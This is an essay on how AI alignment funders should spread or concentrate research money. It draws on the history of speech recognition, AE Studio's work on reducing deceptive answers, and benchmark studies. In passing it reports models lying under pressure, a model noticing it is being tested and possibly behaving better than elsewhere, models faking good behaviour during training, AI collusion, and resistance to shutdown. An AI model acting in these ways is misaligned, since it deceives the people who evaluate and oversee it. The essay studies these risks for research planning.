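AE Studio is a software consultancy that funds research with some of its profits. In late 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced a programme of alignment work that others had overlooked. Like Bourlard, it worried that a field could get stuck at a local optimum, and it argued that trying many overlooked ideas improves the odds that one succeeds. For example, if ten independent ideas each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 18%.

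Three of the ten ideas on the company's first list depended on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, so all three would fail if the devices did not improve quickly enough. The company wanted to use the devices to make alignment researchers more capable, to map human values, and to train AI systems on people's neural reactions. Four other ideas were ways to recruit people, start businesses, hire out engineers or lobby the government, which might be useful but are not research approaches. The remaining three were technical ideas with no direct need for such devices: copying the brain mechanisms behind human kindness, building AI designs whose safety can be proved, and bringing neuroscientists into interpretability.

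AE Studio's best-known result comes from the first of these. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing a statement about themselves and a matching statement about someone else. They hoped a model that represents itself and others similarly would be less likely to deceive. In the main test, the model could keep a valuable object from a burglar by lying about where it was.

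| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

General performance barely fell. The effect is large, but the test is narrow. A model could learn to answer such questions honestly without becoming more honest when it has a goal of its own to protect. This early result justifies a larger test by people who did not invent the method.

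AE Studio could begin alignment research because it had its own income and didn't need a panel's approval, much as IBM could support statistical speech recognition in the 1970s. It guessed that others had overlooked brain-based ideas partly because alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science. That may be less true now, since UK AISI's first 60 grants include projects in cognitive science and economics.

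### Judging progress without an error rate

Alignment research has no counterpart to word error rate. People most want to know how a future system, more capable than any today, will behave when it could do serious harm, but nobody can safely collect a large sample of such behavior. Researchers instead measure things like how often a model gives false answers, helps with dangerous requests or misbehaves in an invented scenario.

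Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether such benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They first collected many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures most of the variation between models. Then they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. For n models with no ties, that is

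ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.9. A funder then learns little from the benchmark beyond what the capability score already showed. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is only 0.3.

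Many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including a test of ethical knowledge and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Some tests of social bias were much less correlated. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more. The study's title refers to the risk that a company could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. A funder who judged grants by TruthfulQA would reward anyone who trained a bigger model.

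A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really do give fewer false answers, that problem may shrink without special funding. A low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark useful, since random scores would also have one. The study can therefore help funders reject some measures of alignment progress, but it does not show them which to adopt.

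*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows how a better-designed test can change the conclusion by separating honesty from accuracy. The test uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, and counts a lie only when the model contradicts its own belief. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many leading models that scored well on tests of truthfulness still lied often under pressure.

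Even a well-designed test can fail if the model detects it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output, and a model that does so may behave better than it would elsewhere. Speech recognisers could not detect a test and change their behaviour, so NIST only had to keep its test recordings secret. Alignment evaluators may also have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use.

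In one promising substitute, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, then ask investigators who do not know the fault to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can compare different methods on the same task, as DARPA did in its speech tests. On one such benchmark, AI investigators using the translations of internal activity did better than those using other tools, sometimes without access to the data that had produced the fault. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

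Resolution argues that theory has better checks than experiments aimed at raising a benchmark score. A proof can be checked, increasingly by computer, but it only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It is often harder to establish whether a real AI system satisfies those assumptions.

Grantmakers therefore rely heavily on judgement. UK AISI first assessed proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, then sent the shortlisted ones to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Reviewers can value a promising idea before it has any results, which would be impossible if approaches were ranked by error rate. But if reviewers doubt an approach, its proponents have no easy way to prove them wrong, because no result in alignment research could yet settle an argument as quickly as the 2011 Switchboard result did in speech recognition.

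## How should alignment funders hedge?

Neglecting deep networks delayed speech recognition by perhaps five years, and most of the people affected were waiting for better dictation. An alignment funder who neglects the approach that turns out to matter could do far more harm, and later tests might not reveal the mistake. Other differences between the two fields also affect how widely a funder should spread its money.

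### What does not carry over from speech

Alignment research has no agreed way to score approaches, which on balance favours spreading funding across them. DARPA's managers knew which speech recogniser was ahead, even if they could not tell which would be ahead in ten years. An alignment funder can also be wrong about which approach is ahead now. In the 100-researcher example, a one-in-four chance of a wrong ranking brought the best split close to even. The drawback of spreading is that a bad approach can continue for years when nobody can show that it has failed.

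If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a ten-year research project is worth less, which favours work that can help soon. But a short deadline also leaves little time to try approaches one after another. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, lists this first among the reasons for running more projects in parallel: "there might not be enough serial time with the teams we have".

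AI companies hold most of the computing power, and only they have access to their unreleased models, whereas in the 1990s a university group could build its own machines and enter the same test as AT&T. This difference favours putting outside money where companies have little reason to put theirs. The most widely used alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that companies want RLHF anyway because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so an outside grant for it would add little. But outside funders cannot afford to train a leading model from scratch, which puts some neglected approaches out of reach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes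 telling the public how companies allocate their computing power. If those figures were broken down by type of safety work, funders could more easily see what companies leave out.

Some alignment findings also make AI more capable, which may speed up the development that worries the funder. Speech recognition funders did not have this problem, because a more capable system was their goal. RLHF made language models more useful as well as safer, since they are erratic and bad at following instructions before such training. This risk is a reason to turn down some neglected ideas and to publish others cautiously. When AE Studio invited people to submit neglected ideas, its form let them mark an idea as too dangerous to spread. But capability gains can also help safety, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves performance than one that reduces it.

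### Concentrate or spread?

The first argument for concentrating is that there may be little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this result.

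Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but thought a shortage of computing power might still slow progress later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, was more sceptical. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks their models can complete with 80% reliability inside the companies. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

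Some research teams already act as if time is short. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, want to work directly on problems "on the critical path to AGI going well", where AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's. Lindsey similarly explains the change at Anthropic by saying that interpretability is "needed for present-day safety work". Neither team is telling every funder to do the same, but a funder who followed their reasoning would back fewer approaches and choose ones that produce results sooner.

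Krakovna (2017) argues in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that different teams should start from different assumptions, because nobody knows what design future systems will have and the subject is "too important to put all the eggs in one basket". Teams could differ on whether future systems will resemble today's or consist of many separately trained parts, and on whether to define a safe goal directly or have the system learn it from examples.

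An advocate of concentrating could reply that a broad portfolio is no use if most of it matures too late. But short timelines do not settle the question alone, as *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues. Let L be the chance that there is plenty of time, s the chance that a slow approach works if there is, and f the chance that a quick approach works in either case. The slow approach is the better bet when

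L × s > f

Suppose there is only a 20% chance of plenty of time. A slow approach with s = 10% then has a 2% chance of success, which is better than a quick approach with a 1% chance but worse than one with a 5% chance. To prefer quick work, a funder has to believe both that time is short and that something can work soon. The interpretability teams believe something can work soon because they already find hidden problems in models with their tools.

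A lack of skilled people constrains the field more than a lack of money, and in models like Kitcher's, a small enough field should put everyone on one approach. Asking an enthusiastic researcher to change subject just for variety would also waste their motivation. *There should be more AI safety orgs* takes the opposite view of the shortage, suggesting that a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably need new ones. However, new organisations can easily duplicate the work of existing ones. A funder gets more variety by recruiting people who would not otherwise join the field, such as neuroscientists, than by moving current researchers between topics.

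An approach may also be neglected for good reason, as most of the GMM-HMM's challengers apparently were. Krakovna considered an approach worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and MIRI qualified because it was exploring a combination of assumptions that nobody else was. Three years later MIRI announced that its main programme had largely failed. Krakovna's test was about coverage, not the odds of success, so the failure doesn't refute it, but it shows that funders also need to judge separately whether an approach can work.

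The same essay shows how hard it is to list the right assumptions. The neglected possibilities it listed included modular systems and less popular learning algorithms, but it did not mention language models. Krakovna's warning that future systems would find cleverer ways to game their rewards has held up much better.

### When approaches fail together

Advocates of spreading funding often complain that the field's approaches are too alike. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes this complaint about several newer organisations, including Redwood and Anthropic, and calls for "way more uncorrelated approaches". Some approaches, such as interpretability and mathematical theory, do look very different, but what matters for hedging is whether the same circumstances would make both fail.

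Dung and Mai tried to work this out for seven alignment methods. They listed seven conditions that might defeat a method:

- Developers will not accept the cost of using it.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
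- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
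| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The methods in the first three rows fit easily into the way companies now train language models, and they have almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten the other two. Three grants for these methods would therefore give a funder much less protection than three grants for methods with different weaknesses.

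The counts are only a rough guide, because Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature without running experiments, and using the counts means assuming that every condition is equally likely. Dung and Mai are also harsher on iterated amplification in their discussion than in their table, since they concede that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude.

Overlap between failures matters because companies increasingly plan to stack several imperfect protections, an approach called defence in depth. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always coincide. Even a 2% chance of a condition that defeats all ten makes the total risk at least 2%, which is 200 million times the risk with independent failures.

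A less reliable method can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the current protection fails in 10% of cases. One candidate fails in only 5% of cases, but the current protection fails in all of those too, so adding it leaves a 5% risk. Another candidate fails in 30% of cases, independently of the current protection, so adding it leaves a 3% risk.

If the first dangerous systems are language models, a safe design of some other kind will not help unless developers use it, which gives supporters of concentration a good answer to the most radical version of this argument. Dung and Mai accept that Scientist AI and iterated amplification would be costly and that private companies would probably refuse to pay. They suggest public projects, which face less competitive pressure. They also favour combining debate with representation engineering, since both might work with language models and only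 one of the seven conditions clearly threatens both, namely that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. That combination is a more practical hedge than avoiding language models altogether, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

The following illustration uses invented chances to show what correlation does to a budget. A funder has $15 million a year and supports ten groups at $1.5 million each. Each group has a 5% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

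1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Now suppose that groups share an assumption which has only a 20% chance of being true, and that they all fail if it is false. To keep each group's overall chance at 5%, its chance must be 25% when the assumption holds. If all ten share the assumption, the result is

0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) = 0.19

| How the ten groups are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.40 |
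| Five pairs, each with its own assumption | 0.37 |
| Two sets of five, each with its own assumption | 0.28 |
| All ten share one assumption | 0.19 |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.05 |

Putting two groups on the same idea barely lowers the chance of success, so a funder can reasonably do it. Having all ten groups rely on one assumption halves that chance. Adding more groups would then help little, because the chance of success can't exceed the 20% chance that the assumption is true. AE Studio calculates that 100 neglected approaches with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would give more than 99%. As the company says, both figures assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently.

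The funder could instead give $5 million each to three groups. If their chances of success were independent, each would need a chance of about 16% for the three together to match the 0.40. Concentrating the money would then be better only if a bit more than three times the money made a group at least three times as likely to succeed. That could happen where an approach needs a large team or a lot of computing power. The comparison also holds only if somebody would recognise a success, which is doubtful in a field without an agreed score.

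### What a funder could do about it

The simplest hedge is to reserve a share of the budget for neglected work. In the example of the 100 researchers, moving ten people to the less promising method gained about half of the possible benefit, so a reserve of 10% to 20% is a sensible start. A large programme can run such a reserve alongside its main effort, as DARPA did with its "Novel Approaches" money. The reserve is hard to spend well, however. Staff who must spend it every year may fund weak proposals or relabel ordinary ones, while staff who are allowed to leave it unspent may use only a small part, as NSF's officers did with their exploratory grants. A funder could carry unspent money over to the next year's reserve instead of returning it to the main budget. It could also count work as neglected only if it relies on different assumptions from the funder's other grants, so that an old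 method with a new name would not qualify.

Speech recognition offers some support for five-year grants, since gains that ICSI's researchers had glimpsed on small tasks took eight years to appear on large ones. Evidence from HHMI and the ERC is mixed on whether long grants encourage risk-taking. In alignment, the obvious objection is that superintelligence may arrive before a five-year grant ends. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and put the result into an existing forecasting model, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, but a five-year grant made now would run until late 2031. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee two years of funding and promise three more unless a stated condition fails. Resolution's grant already has a guaranteed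 part and a conditional part.

Unpopular work also needs judges who do not all use the popular methods. Even judges from the same field often disagree about alignment proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals, let them discuss their differences, and kept only the 92 pairs where the preferences were strong. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on ordinary pairs is presumably lower. With this much disagreement, one panel's rejection is weak evidence against a proposal. Separate judges may, however, become too friendly with each other to reject anything. A panel could guard against this by including one informed critic who has no veto but whose objections the others must answer in writing.

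The funder and the group then have to agree on milestones, which should be based on how the approach is supposed to work. An early neural speech group might have promised to show that errors fell as its networks grew, rather than to beat the GMM-HMM. AE Studio, which works on making models represent themselves and others similarly, might aim to keep a model honest when the model has a goal of its own to protect. A theory group might aim to prove a known result from weaker assumptions.

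A group can meet such milestones for years without affecting any real system, and it has an incentive to choose easy ones. At least one milestone should therefore require a result that outsiders can use or check. For example, an interpretability method could have to find a fault that other researchers have planted in a model.

Stopping rules are easier to agree on before anyone has a career invested in the outcome. The rule should name a test big enough to be informative, because failing a poor test proves little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approach has a 10% chance of working. A good test passes 80% of approaches that work and 20% of those that don't. If the approach fails, its chance drops to

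(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.7%

If a test is so small that only 40% of the approaches that work pass it, failing it lowers the chance that an approach works only to 7.7%. Bourlard and Morgan's early hybrids would have failed such a test.

A little direct evidence supports deciding in advance when to stop a project. Jaffe and Sherburn made one AI model reason for longer between experiments. It often began to predict its results and to list the conditions under which it would abandon a run. It used its computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the difference could be due to chance, and the extra reasoning may have helped in other ways besides prompting these plans. A fixed rule can still end a good project just before it works. Letting a different funder take over the staff and code would reduce the harm from that mistake.

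Shared computing and tools would help small groups whose ideas need testing at scale, as SRI's recogniser helped ICSI. Jaffe and Sherburn price one powerful graphics processor at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, $1.5 million would run about 68 of them for a year, which is enough for many experiments but far too little to train a leading model. Shared tools can also favour the dominant approach, since software built for studying language models doesn't help researchers working on a different design. A funder could set aside part of the money to adapt the tools for other designs.

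When a funder ends support for an approach, it can still pay a few people to keep the code running, record failed experiments and teach newcomers. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. Their example is a type of agent designed not to resist being switched off, which would become much more valuable if resistance to shutdown proved a serious problem in ordinary models. Preserving code matters less now that AI can rewrite old programs cheaply. AI cannot so easily recover what a dispersed group knew about why its experiments failed, so a funder with little money should pay for the records first.

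### Would AI make neglected ideas cheap to test?

If AI systems can run experiments well, a funder may no longer have to choose so carefully which neglected ideas deserve a trial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the original estimates, this length doubled every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

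TasteVal tests the choice of experiments separately from the programming. In each of its eight tasks, one AI decides what to try and interprets the results, while another writes the code and runs it. Every model tested uses the same second AI, as do the 24 human experts who set the standard. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on one graphics processor. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2.

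Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The tasks included training models to withstand hostile prompts, so some were close to alignment work. The money that supports one group in the ten-group illustration would pay for about 5,300 attempts at $282 each.

Those savings apply to problems with a quick, clear score, which most neglected alignment ideas lack. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had seen the score.

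The models also showed little originality. None of their 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a major component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Originality matters less to a funder who wants to test a neglected idea, because that funder already has the idea. How the models handled chance matters more. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Early results for a new approach tend to be small and noisy, so a tester who doesn't check this variation could reject a good idea or encourage a hopeless one.

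Other evidence suggests that AI does better at measurable work than at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it may have sped up less on other tasks.

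Automated research would therefore favour ideas with easily measured results unless funders corrected for it. Suppose a funder spends $100,000 on testing each of two neglected ideas. An AI can test the first for $282 per test, while the second needs human experts and costs $9,123 per test. A year later, the first idea has about 355 results and the second has about 11. The first will look much better supported even if both are equally good, much as GMMs benefited from suiting the computers of the 1990s.

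Relying on a few AI models to run the tests could create a new correlated failure, because the models' blind spots would affect the tests of every approach. A second model or a human group should check important results. Waiting for testing to get even cheaper is also risky, because the same tools speed up work on AI capabilities. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it sets off no further acceleration.

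A funder can use the cheap tests straight away on neglected ideas that have a clear measure, and spend the savings on expert judgement of the others. It should also use some of the savings to develop measures for the ideas that lack them. Until those measures exist, it should compare the two kinds of idea by what each result shows rather than by the number of results.
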